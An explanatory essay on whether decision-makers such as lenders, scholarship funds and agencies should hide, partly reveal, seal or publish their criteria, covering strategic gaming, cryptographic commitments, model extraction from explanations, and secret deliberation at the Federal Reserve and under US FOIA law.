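Hiding the formula from the worker works better than disclosing it if the employer cares enough about balance between the tasks and she only slightly prefers one of them. It also works better if she is very cautious and the employer can measure her results accurately. When luck affects the two results independently, counting both about equally averages some of it out, and a formula that favours one task loses part of this benefit. Choosing the formula by coin toss is therefore more attractive when luck plays little part or affects both results in the same way.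 In extreme versions of these cases, the employer gains almost as much as if it knew which task she preferred.

The case for the coin depends heavily on the restriction to straight-line formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could use any pay formula, some complicated published one would give the worker the same incentives at lower cost. They defend the coin because it is much easier to describe and understand. It also works just as well if the employer chooses the odds while the worker is working, and at least as well if the employer picks the formula after seeing her results.

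Uncertain weights seem well suited to rating a hospital that can meet its waiting-time targets slightly more easily than it can provide good follow-up care, especially if the chief executive could lose their job over a bad rating. They may also suit law school rankings. Ederer and colleagues describe how schools responded to the formula published by *U.S. News* by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and creating jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine said it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details".

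### When people guess wrong

Lazear's taxpayer knows how many items the auditors will check, and the worker knows both pay formulas and the odds of each. By contrast, someone applying to a lender with a secret formula has to guess the rule, and the lender has to predict her guess.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* measures the effect of secrecy with the *price of opacity*. This is the decision-maker's error rate when subjects respond to their estimate of a hidden rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the same rule after seeing it. A positive price means that secrecy causes more mistakes.

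The scholarship fund from the model of gaming is an example of this. When it published a cutoff of 70, it selected exactly the applicants with honest scores of 60 or more, since each would fake up to 10 points. Suppose it keeps the cutoff secret instead, and applicants believe it is 68. The fund then rejects everyone with an honest score from 60 to 69, because those below 68 fake only enough to reach 68 and those with 68 or 69 see no need to fake anything.

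| Real cutoff | What applicants believe | Honest scores that succeed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70, because the fund published it | 60 and above | 0 |
| 70 | 68 | 70 and above | 10 |
| 70 | 72 | 62 and above | 2 |
| 60 | 60, because the fund published it | 50 and above | 10 |
| 60 | 58 | 60 and above | 0 |

If applicants' beliefs are off by two points, ten of them can thus lose a scholarship. The last two rows show the opposite effect. If the fund had never raised its cutoff above 60, secrecy would have helped a great deal, because unqualified applicants who aimed for 58 would have fallen short. A decision-maker can hide its rule from people who might game it, or it can adjust the rule to allow for gaming, but doing both can be worse than doing either alone. After the adjustment, it relies on qualified people to game the rule by the right amount, and they need to know the rule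 to do that.

In the model, secrecy can only change a result from acceptance to rejection, because an applicant who knows the rule can always do at least as well as one who is guessing. Secrecy therefore improves accuracy only if it keeps out more unqualified people than qualified ones.

Hiding a rule must increase errors, making the price of opacity positive, if it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule would misjudge. Suppose a published rule would get 5 decisions in 100 wrong, and hiding it would change 12 of the 100 results. At most 5 of those changes can correct a mistake, so at least 7 create a new one, and the number of mistakes rises from 5 to at least 7.

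The researchers also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. The simulated lender used a rule designed to withstand gaming, and each applicant estimated it from a sample of past decisions. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the lender's error rate. It still added about 4 points when they had seen 4,096 decisions. With small samples, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved if they had known the rule.

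Applicants who knew few people on the site suffered most, because they had fewer decisions to learn from. In one example, a user would have got her loan if she had reported her true details. Almost everyone she knew on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too.

The loan requests were real, but the applicants' responses were simulated. The lender also assumed that applicants would guess its rule correctly. If it could have predicted their wrong guesses, it could have adjusted the rule, but hiding a rule makes those guesses much harder to predict. In the Nairobi phone experiment, where real people responded, the robust rule for income did better in public than in secret. This fits the theory, but the difference was tiny.

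### Guessing from last year's rule

Applicants to a university often know the cutoffs from previous years but not the one that will apply to them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges people one after another and changes its rule as it learns from its mistakes. Each person sees all the past rules, takes a weighted average of them and changes her features to suit that average. The most recent rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

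Earlier work established a limit on how many mistakes a decision-maker can make in the worst case when it publishes its current rule. Shao and colleagues show that hiding the rule can multiply this number by 1/(1−γ), where γ is higher when people have longer memories of past rules. That means twice as many mistakes if γ is 0.5 and ten times as many if γ is 0.9. People with long memories keep aiming at old rules after the decision-maker has changed them, so each correction takes longer to take effect.

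In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of starting points from which people can arrive at the same features. Standard models assume that someone who can't win acceptance leaves her features alone, so if the decision-maker wrongly rejects her, it sees her true features and can learn from them. But someone following an outdated rule may change her features even though this can't help her. The decision-maker then sees only her changed features, and if 20 kinds of applicant could have ended up with them, it learns much less from the mistake. Shao and colleagues offer a method whose worst case is, roughly, no more than the two multipliers combined.

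These results depend heavily on how people behave. Applicants in the model follow the average of past rules and don't try to work out how the decision-maker will change its rule next. When several options look equally good to them, they may pick the one that causes the most trouble. The model also assumes that the decision-maker doesn't randomise, and that at least one of the rules it is considering would judge everyone correctly once people had adapted to it.

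If the decision-maker already knew that rule, it could use it every year and make no mistakes, even without publishing the current version, because applicants could learn everything they needed from the past rules. The harm comes from keeping the rule secret while changing it. The tenfold increase is in the worst case, so a typical university wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes, but a decision-maker can't assume that secrecy is the safe choice while it is still working out its rule.

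### Revealing part of the rule

Many organisations only partly describe their criteria to applicants. A technology company might tell candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees, two common ways of organising data, without revealing the questions. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues study how much a decision-maker should reveal in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). In their model, applicants start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible rule is. The decision-maker then names a set of rules that must include the real one, and applicants rule out the others.

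In an invented example, a company's interview covers one of four topics, and applicants think each is equally likely. The job is worth 10 to every applicant. On the same scale, the effort of preparing a topic is 4 for a good programmer, who can revise it, and 8 for a weak one, who has to memorise answers.

| What the company reveals | Value of preparing one topic | Who prepares | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
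| Nothing | 2.5 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two possible topics | 5 | Good programmers, who revise both | Good programmers |
| The exact topic | 10 | Everyone | Everyone |

Naming two topics makes preparation worthwhile for the people the company wants and too much effort for the others. This is close to Lazear's list of 49 items. Partial disclosure works here because good programmers can prepare with less effort. If weak programmers could memorise a topic with an effort of 4, the company couldn't separate them from the good ones by choosing how many topics to name.

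The company also has to know what applicants believe about the rule and how hard it is for them to prepare. Cohen and colleagues show that finding the best set of rules to reveal is NP-hard if applicants' beliefs can take any form, even when a single number describes how qualified each applicant is. The problem becomes manageable if applicants consider every rule equally likely, as in the example.

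Applicants in the model also believe the announcement and infer nothing from the company's choice of what to reveal. In other ways, real applicants may be less sophisticated than the model assumes. In the experiment on hiding personal facts from an algorithm, a general explanation of how the algorithm worked led people to make worse choices. A company that names two topics may likewise confuse some of the good programmers it hopes to help.

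### Publishing a rule that includes chance

A decision-maker can make its decisions less predictable while fully disclosing its criteria. The scholarship fund could publish a table showing the chance of a scholarship at each score, rising from zero at 55 to certainty at 65. Suppose the chance rises by just under 10 percentage points for each extra point. A scholarship is worth 10 to an applicant, so faking one more point gains her slightly less than 1 on average and costs her 1, which leaves nobody with a reason to fake.

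With the table, the fund would make about 2.5 mistakes on average, mostly by rejecting people with scores in the low 60s. That is a quarter as many as with a published cutoff of 60, and no qualified applicants would have to fake points, as some would with a cutoff of 70. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) cites a more general result from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. When decisions rest on a single feature, committing to a random rule can make them more accurate, and people are better off not gaming the best such rule.

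The scholarship applicants know the odds but not the result of the draw. Ahmadi and colleagues ask whether a decision-maker should also reveal the result before people respond. Their decision-maker judges a long series of people and picks a rule at random for each one, using odds it has published. To find the worst case, they imagine an opponent who knows the odds and chooses each person to cause mistakes.

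If people respond before the decision-maker draws a rule, the number of extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can keep growing in proportion to the number of people judged. If they see the drawn rule first, a method that Ahmadi and colleagues propose makes at most about 100 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions and 10,000 in a million, leaving aside constants and the number of rules it chooses between. The limit on the extra error rate therefore falls from about 10% to 1%. This holds if the opponent chooses the people in advance.

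The random draw prevents the opponent from picking someone the rule is sure to misjudge. Once the opponent has chosen, showing the rule to that person does no further harm in this model, and it lets a qualified person see what she has to do to be accepted. The scholarship fund can do well without revealing the draw because it already knows which scores it wants and how hard they are to fake. Ederer and colleagues' employer has to hide the result of its coin flip because a worker who knew it would do only the task that paid.

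A published lottery treats people with the same score differently, which some applicants will consider unfair even if they all face the same odds. Applicants also can't easily check that the fund keeps to those odds. If the fund turns down an applicant with 63 points, she can see that the published odds gave her almost an 80% chance, but she can't tell from one refusal whether the fund used them. An auditor could check by comparing the published table with the results for several hundred applicants.

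## What changes if the criteria are revealed only after the decision?

A decision-maker that worries about gaming can withhold its criteria until it has decided. Applicants can't time a one-week loan to suit a formula they have never seen, and afterwards they can still check whether the lender added up their points correctly. But people can't follow a rule they haven't been told about, and a lender that doesn't have to show its formula until later can write it after seeing who applied.

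### Rules that arrive too late to follow

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller illustrated the problem of notice in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with the story of Rex, a well-meaning king who keeps failing to make law. Rex writes a code but keeps it as a state secret. When this proves unpopular, he offers to settle each year's disputes at the start of the following year, with full reasons, so that he can use hindsight. His subjects explain that they need to know the rules beforehand so that they can act on them. Fuller concluded that a system of rules must, among other things, be public and prospective to count as law at all.

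Criminal law applies this idea most strictly. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights forbid punishing people under a criminal law made after they acted. Legal systems vary much more in how far they extend the principle to civil and administrative matters.

Refusing someone a loan isn't a punishment, and the strength of Fuller's objection depends on what the applicant could have done with the information. If she had known two years ago that each bill was worth 2 points, she might have paid her phone bill before buying a sofa. She could have done much less about her years at one address. Knowing that the lender asks for payslips only above a stated income of $60,000 would not have helped her if she meant to report her income honestly.

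A lender can therefore answer part of the objection by announcing early what it wants people to do, such as paying bills on time, and holding back the rest. But an applicant who pays 20 of 24 bills may believe she has done enough, and she would have needed to see the weights and the cutoff to know that she hadn't.

### Writing the rule around a favourite

Suppose the lender has money for one more loan and two applicants left, both with nearly full credit cards. Ann paid 22 bills and has lived at her address for 2 years. Ben paid 18 bills and has lived at his address for 9 years. If the formula gives 2 points per bill and 1 point per year, Ann wins 46 to 45. If it gives 1 point for each, Ben wins 27 to 24. Both formulas look reasonable to someone who sees them only afterwards, so a loan officer who prefers Ben can choose the second and truthfully report that Ben scored higher.

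People may do this without noticing. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a man and others about a woman. The applicant was either streetwise but short of formal education, or well educated but short of street experience.

Participants saw the same strengths in a man and a woman who had the same file, but they changed their view of what the job required to fit the man. They rated education as more important when the male applicant was educated than when he was streetwise, and they didn't adjust the criteria this way for women. For a job as a professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women.

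In the last experiment, some participants had to say which qualities mattered before they learned the applicant's sex. This eliminated the discrimination, which suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause it and weren't just an excuse made up afterwards. But the experiments were small, and the participants weren't hiring a real police chief.

Across six studies in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004), participants let social group influence their choices between people, then justified those choices with more acceptable criteria. People can do the same when they judge evidence. Tierney and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment with future parents who believed that home care was better for children but planned to use day care. The parents read about two supposed scientific studies with different methods and opposite conclusions, and they tended to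 prefer whichever method had supported day care.

Evidence from real selection processes is less direct, because it concerns how much discretion evaluators have, not when they set their criteria. In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu (2024) studied hiring for public-sector jobs across Brazil after a change that reduced employers' discretion. Where employers limited discretion within their existing selection methods, or added new impartial ones, the gap between men's and women's chances of being hired fell by a third. Dropping subjective methods such as interviews didn't help. This fits the idea that evaluators do better when they are held to fixed standards, but it doesn't show that announcing the standards early would be enough.

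Having to explain a decision afterwards may be a weak check on decision-makers, because people who can choose their reasons after deciding can usually find some that will satisfy a colleague. Abebe, Brooke and colleagues (2026), in *Organisational Values, Self-Image and Inclusion*, tested something close to this in a business plan competition. As judges reviewed more applications, they became less likely to recommend women, and the quality of their decisions fell. The decline disappeared when the organisers told judges that the organisation was committed to equal opportunity. Requiring judges to justify their decisions to their peers had a weaker effect.

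### Sealing the rule in advance

The participants in the police chief experiment had to state their criteria before they knew whom those criteria would help. A lender can do the same without telling applicants anything, by putting its formula in a sealed envelope and leaving it with someone trustworthy before the first application arrives. Cryptography offers a version of the envelope that needs no trusted keeper:

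1. The lender writes its formula in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. It decides the applications.
4. It publishes the formula and the random number. Anyone can now compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

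If the lender changes a single digit of the formula, the fingerprint changes completely. With a good hash function, the lender has no practical way to find another file with the same fingerprint, so it can't swap Ann's formula for Ben's after reading their applications. Applicants can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the formula either, but they can guess at files and check whether the fingerprints match.

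The lender needs the random number because a short rule is easy to guess. Suppose applicants know what kind of formula the lender uses but not the numbers in it. They think a bill earns 1 to 10 points, a low card balance 0 to 50, and a year at one address 0 to 5, with a cutoff from 1 to 100. That makes 10 × 51 × 6 × 100 = 306,000 possible formulas, and a laptop can compute all their fingerprints in seconds. An applicant who finds the one that matches the lender's fingerprint knows the full criteria before she applies. If the file also contains a random number of 256 binary digits, she would have to try each formula with about 10⁷⁷ different numbers, which no computer could do.

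The lender could still cheat by publishing 50 fingerprints for 50 formulas and later revealing only the formula that suits it. Applicants therefore need to know that there is just one fingerprint for each round of decisions. The lender could also refuse to reveal the formula, or could have fingerprinted nonsense instead of a formula. Everyone would then know that it had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, so a regulator might reasonably assume the worst.

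Fingerprints can also help the scholarship fund that gives each score a published chance of success. Applicants couldn't tell from one refusal whether the fund had used the stated odds. To reassure them, the fund can seal its list of applicants and the program that makes the draw, then start the program with a number from a public source, such as the following Saturday's state lottery. Anyone with the list and the program can then repeat the draw and get the same result. If the fund chose the starting number itself, it could keep trying numbers until a friend won, which would take about ten attempts for a friend with a 10% chance.

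### Proving that the rule was followed without opening it

Once the lender reveals its sealed formula, next year's applicants know it. If the lender wants to reuse the formula, it can instead use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a common teaching example, a colour-blind friend suspects that a red ball and a green ball are identical. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours can say each time whether he swapped them. A guesser would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts, so after 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

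The lender can seal its formula, the applicant's file and her score separately, and prove that the sealed formula, applied to the sealed file, gives the sealed score. The applicant can ask the lender to open her file and score to confirm that it calculated the score with the formula it fixed in advance. The lender can also prove facts about the formula, for example that her score would have been the same if she had been a man.

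Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) develop this idea for economic mechanisms, such as the rules for selling something. The organiser commits to hidden rules and then proves that it followed them, without ever fully revealing them. It can also prove properties of the rules to participants before they act. A lender could use this to prove in advance that paying another bill never lowers anyone's score. That would give applicants some of the notice Fuller wanted, although they still wouldn't know how many bills were enough.

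*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar tools to governments that want access to encrypted data under rules that may be secret. It proposes a system of records that the public can audit without seeing the data or the rules, and that officials can't backdate. Here the secrecy lasts indefinitely, so people can learn that officials obeyed a rule but can't debate whether it was acceptable.

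Such proofs take a lot of computing to produce. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one system for proving facts about machine-learning models did not yet extend beyond logistic regression. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, so it is close to what the lender in the loan example does, but much simpler than a large neural network.

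Even a perfect proof shows only that the lender followed the formula it sealed, so a lender that seals a bad formula and follows it exactly will pass every check. The proof doesn't check the data either, so it may cover a file that wrongly marks the March bill as late. If the lender knew who would apply when it sealed the formula, it could still have written the formula around Ben. Someone who is refused a loan under a formula she sees a month later has had no more notice than Rex's subjects. Sealing a rule deals only with the risk that the decision-maker will change it, so it needs to be combined with early advice on conduct and an outside check of whether the rule is any good.

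### What four refusal letters give away

Suppose the lender keeps its formula sealed but sends each applicant her score. Four applicants compare letters:

| Applicant | Bills paid | Low card balance | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 18 | No | 4 | 40 |
| Beth | 20 | No | 4 | 44 |
| Carl | 18 | No | 7 | 43 |
| Dev | 18 | Yes | 4 | 70 |

Beth paid two more bills than Ada and scored 4 points more, so a bill is worth 2 points. Carl's three extra years earned him 3 points, so a year is worth 1. Dev differs from Ada only in his card balance, which must be worth 30. Ada's bills and years account for all 40 of her points, so the starting value is zero. Four letters are therefore enough to find all four unknown numbers in the formula, the three weights and the starting value.

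The applicants don't have to differ so neatly, as long as their letters give four independent equations. But if everyone who paid an extra bill had also lived at her address for an extra year, they could learn only that a bill and a year are worth 3 points together. The four applicants also can't tell what balance the lender counts as low, or that it stops adding points after ten years. With an online calculator, they could find the 30% limit in about seven tries by testing 50% and then repeatedly halving the remaining range.

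Some explanations make even the four letters unnecessary. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations that give the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a simple weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them.

A neural network is harder to reconstruct, but a basic one with a single hidden layer divides its inputs into regions and computes a weighted sum in each. The gradient is constant within a region, so if two nearby inputs have different gradients, a boundary must lie between them. The difference between the gradients gives the weights of the hidden unit that switches on or off at that boundary, up to a sign. Milli and colleagues find the boundaries by repeatedly halving the distance between two points, then work out the missing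 signs. The number of explanations they need grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of features.

They also trained copies of image classifiers, some using only the original's outputs and others using gradients as well.

| Task | Model | Queries with explanations | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | One layer | 1 | 784 |
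| Recognising handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| Recognising objects in photos | Small convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, explanations reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the explanations by averaging over similar images makes them easier for people to read, but it offered almost no protection.

### Advice about what to change

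Gradients mean little to most applicants. A *counterfactual explanation* is easier to use because it describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your savings had been $2,000 higher". It also reveals a point where the lender's decision changes, which helps anyone trying to copy or game the rule.

Suppose a second lender uses a weighted sum of savings and monthly income. It refuses someone with savings of $3,000 and an income of $2,000 a month, and its letter tells her that the nearest profile it would have approved has savings of $5,000 and an income of $3,000. If "nearest" means the shortest straight line on a graph, that line meets the cutoff at a right angle, and its direction gives the weights. Savings rise by $2,000 and income by $1,000, so savings count twice as much. The approved profile lies exactly on the cutoff, which in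 thousands of dollars is 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. She can therefore work out from one letter that the lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least $13,000.

How much leaks depends on how the lender measures distance. If it minimises the total change in dollars, it will tell her only to raise her savings to $5,500. She learns that savings count for more than income, but not by how much. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen questions can recover a linear rule exactly. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) summarises the result, one counterfactual is enough with straight-line distance, while measures like total change require one more than the number of features. With three features, that is again four. A letter that suggests changing one thing therefore tends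 to reveal less than one that adjusts everything at once, and is easier to follow.

More complicated rules can leak too. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives a method for exactly reconstructing decision trees and combinations of them. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The method assumes the lender always gives the best possible counterfactual, but real lenders may give cruder advice, and they normally give it only to people they refuse. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that a copy of the lender's model trained on this one-sided information tends to put the cutoff in the wrong place, and proposes a way to reduce the error.

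Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that no type of explanation is always dangerous and no defence always works. In one study they discuss, a copy of a model trained with counterfactuals agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries on census data. Offering people several different counterfactuals gives them more choice, but it also made the model easier to copy. Refusing to explain anything is only a partial defence, because attackers can build their own explanations from the decisions they observe.

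Most of these attacks rely on someone being able to send the system unlimited invented cases, but an ordinary applicant gets only one letter, about her own file. Copying the model is a more realistic threat when a lender runs an online eligibility checker, or when a fraudster can apply under many names, like the man in Kenya with 30 SIM cards. However, an applicant can game the decision without copying the whole model if she knows about one feature she can fake, and she may learn about it from a single letter sent to someone in a similar position.

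Explanations can also reveal private details about the people they describe. If Ada posts a letter online showing that she scored 36 points for bills and 4 for her address, anyone who knows the weights can work out that she missed six bills and moved in four years ago. Oksuz and colleagues describe similar attacks that recover a customer's private details from a leaked explanation.

Other attacks use the distance between a person and her counterfactual to guess whether the lender used her record to build its model. In the strongest result cited from one study of home-loan data, the attack correctly identified about 5% of the people whose records the lender had used, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on two other datasets, it did little better than guessing.

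### Choosing which advice to give

Applicants will act on the advice they get, so a lender can choose that advice with their response in mind. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models a lender that prepares a limited set of explanations and gives one to each refused applicant. The applicant follows it if approval is worth more to her than the effort. Limiting the number of explanations makes it harder for outsiders to work out the lender's whole decision rule.

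Suppose a loan is worth 10 to an applicant who has a 70% chance of repaying, and the lender breaks even at 80%. Paying her credit card down to half its limit would cost her 3 and raise her chance of repaying to 82%. Clearing the card would cost her 8 and raise it to 92%. Either would get her the loan. Most earlier methods would recommend the cheaper option, but Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's lender tells her to clear the card, because she will still think it worth doing and the lender will earn more from her.

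They argue that this is also good for her, since she ends up in better financial health. That may often be true of credit card debt. But she might have had a better use for the money, and she can't weigh that if the lender doesn't mention the cheaper option. If the lender writes "you would qualify if you cleared your card", the statement is accurate, but she may well think she has to clear it.

The lender can also adjust its decisions to fit the advice. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez show that the most profitable policy then has no single cutoff. The lender refuses some applicants who would be profitable as they are, because they can reach a better profile in the set of explanations. Someone with an 85% chance of repaying might already be profitable, but the lender turns her down so that she will pay off her credit card and reapply with a 92% chance. This resembles the raised cutoffs that force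 qualified people to make an extra effort to prove themselves, except that here the effort is supposed to benefit them.

Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, but when the lender's policy is fixed, a simple method that adds one explanation at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their methods on credit card records and on loans from the American website LendingClub. The lender earned more with these methods than when it explained nothing, gave the advice that was easiest to follow, or gave a varied set of advice. With 400 types of applicant in the loan data, 20 explanations were enough for a clear advantage. Much of this advantage remained when applicants sometimes saw a second explanation, meant for someone else, and followed whichever suited them better.

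In the credit card data, the most profitable explanations offered nothing to people over 60, because younger groups were larger. Requiring some explanations for every age group corrected this. Without that requirement, a lender could send every refused applicant a letter and still leave some groups with no advice they could use.

The data on borrowers were real, but the researchers simulated how people would respond and assumed how hard each change would be. They also assumed that anyone who reaches a given profile is as likely to repay as the people who already had it, which rules out gaming by definition. An applicant who clears her card with a week's loan from her brother has the same profile as one who saved for a year, so the model gives them the same chance of repaying. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption will probably fail in practice. A lender that can't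 tell the two applicants apart would do better to base its advice on paying bills, which is hard to fake, than on the card balance.

Advice also loses its value if the lender changes its formula before the applicant comes back. In the model, anyone who follows the explanation is sure to be approved, but a real applicant could spend a year paying bills and then find that the cutoff has gone up. The lender could promise in its letter to honour the advice for a fixed period, say 18 months, even if it changes the formula for everyone else.

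## Should deliberation stay secret while it is under way?

An American jury deliberates in secret, but the rules it applies are public. The judge reads out the law in open court and the jurors hear the evidence there, so anyone who attends knows what they have to decide. The jurors then withdraw to a room that nobody else may enter, and return a verdict without giving reasons.

A lender could publish its formula on its website and still have two loan officers argue in private about an applicant with 68 points. Closed deliberation is therefore different from secret criteria and needs a different defence. A lender hides its formula because applicants might change their card balances to suit it. By the time the officers meet, the applicant can do little to her file except correct it. The case for keeping her out depends mainly on how the officers would behave if she were listening.

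### Reasons for closing the door

One reason to keep deliberation secret is to protect candour. In 1993, American politicians wanted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to publish full records of its interest-rate meetings. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that members tested new ideas at these meetings and rejected many of them. He feared that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*).

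Secrecy also makes it easier for people to change their minds. Someone who speaks frankly in public may later find it embarrassing to retreat. James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution at a closed convention in 1787, thought that if the delegates had committed themselves in public, they would have felt bound to stand by what they had said.

A juror in a gang trial may need protection even if she is frank and never wavers. People who want to bribe or threaten her have less reason to try if they can't find out what she argued.

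Fourth, records of a discussion can mislead. Suppose a loan officer writes "four years at this address seems short" and then decides that it doesn't matter. An applicant who reads the note may put off moving house for no reason. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), a federal appeals court gave this kind of confusion as one reason agencies may withhold drafts.

All four are claims about people, who have careers and neighbours, so they don't automatically extend to an AI system's reasoning.

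### Arguing in public, bargaining in private

Jon Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compares Madison's convention with the French assembly that wrote a constitution between 1789 and 1791. The French deputies met in front of noisy public galleries, and lists of those who had voted the wrong way circulated in Paris.

Elster distinguishes arguing, in which people appeal to impartial reasons, from bargaining, in which they use threats and promises. An audience makes open self-interest embarrassing, so a deputy who wants a subsidy for his region has to explain why it would be good for the country, and he may then have to accept other things that follow from his explanation. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". But an audience also rewards showing off and makes it harder to back down. People may argue better behind closed doors, but they can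 also switch to bargaining. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, which met in secret, a delegate from Delaware warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally if the large ones didn't give way.

*Behind Closed Doors* (2004), by another political theorist, Simone Chambers, describes a similar trade-off. A small private group can examine an argument closely, but its members may appeal to interests they share and never hear from anyone who would object. Speakers in public have to address everyone, but they may rely on flattery and vague slogans, which Chambers calls "plebiscitary reason". On her account, the quality of a closed discussion depends a good deal on who is in the room. Two loan officers who own their homes might never question a rule that gives points for years at one address, but a colleague who rents might question it at once.

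Chambers doesn't think better discussion is enough to justify secrecy. She told the news site IVN that people who deliberate behind closed doors must be ready to give "reasons and justifications" for doing so. Dennis Thompson develops this requirement in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens of a democracy need to know what their government does in order to judge it, but some policies fail if everyone knows about them. Thompson considers two compromises. The government can keep something secret for a limited time, or publish the general policy and hide the details. Either way, he argues, the decision to keep the secret must be public so that citizens can debate it.

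Thompson's condition is more demanding than the philosopher Immanuel Kant's test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as "hypothetical publicity". Kant asks whether people could announce the principle they are acting on without defeating their own purpose, whereas Thompson wants them to announce and defend it. Jury secrecy meets Thompson's condition because everyone knows that juries meet in private, and legislators could change the rule. A university that secretly asked a committee of donors to review its admissions decisions would not meet it.

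### Where American law draws the line

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which may withhold records under nine exemptions. Exemption 5 includes the *deliberative process privilege*, which protects documents that are both predecisional and deliberative. A document is predecisional if officials wrote it before the agency decided, and deliberative if it was part of working out what to decide. A memo recommending that the agency refuse a permit is both. A table of river temperatures may come before the decision, but it usually isn't deliberative because it only reports facts. A memo that explains the decision afterwards isn't predecisional.

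In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. The board's General Counsel decides whether to bring a complaint, and Sears wanted to see the internal memoranda behind these decisions. The court treated them differently depending on what the General Counsel had decided:

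- If the General Counsel refused to bring a complaint, the case was over. The memorandum gave the reasons for a final decision, so the public could see it.
- If the General Counsel brought a complaint, the case went on to the board. The memorandum was then a step towards a decision that nobody had made yet, so it was exempt.

The court reasoned that publishing an explanation after a decision could not make the decision worse, as long as the earlier advice stayed protected. It also thought the public had little interest in the reasons for policies an agency had rejected, but a strong interest in the reasons it had acted on. If agencies could withhold those reasons, they could build up a body of "secret law". Internal advice loses its protection if an agency adopts it as its official reason. The NLRB's *Advice Memos* page now carries the memoranda that direct staff to dismiss charges.

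The line between deliberation and decision is harder to draw when a draft ends a discussion without becoming a decision. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule about the structures that draw cooling water into power stations and factories. It had to consult two wildlife agencies, whose staff drafted opinions in 2013 that the rule would endanger protected species. The wildlife agencies never issued those drafts. The Environmental Protection Agency changed its rule, and the final opinion found no such danger. The environmental group Sierra Club asked for the drafts. According to the Department of Justice, an appeals court ordered the release of some of them because it considered them the wildlife agencies' final view of the rule as it stood in 2013.

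The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 7 votes to 2. Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2021), in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc*, held that a draft is final if the agency treated it as settled, not merely because nothing comes after it. According to *When Is a Draft Not a Draft*, a summary of the case by the law firm Jones Walker, the court rejected a test based on the draft's effects. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that a draft like this has much the same effect as a final opinion, because an agency that receives one will usually change its plans.

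The ruling protects staff who put a frank warning in a draft, but it gives weak support to the argument that releasing drafts confuses readers. The abandoned draft appears to have helped change the rule, so someone who read only the final opinion would understand less about why the rule took its final form. An agency can also label a draft as a draft, which removes much of the risk that readers will mistake it for a decision.

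In 2016, Congress barred agencies from using the privilege to withhold records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

### The Federal Reserve discovers its transcripts

The committee that sets US interest rates has seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks, and twelve of these members vote at any one time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had been in the archives all along. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended this to all future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they expected publication.

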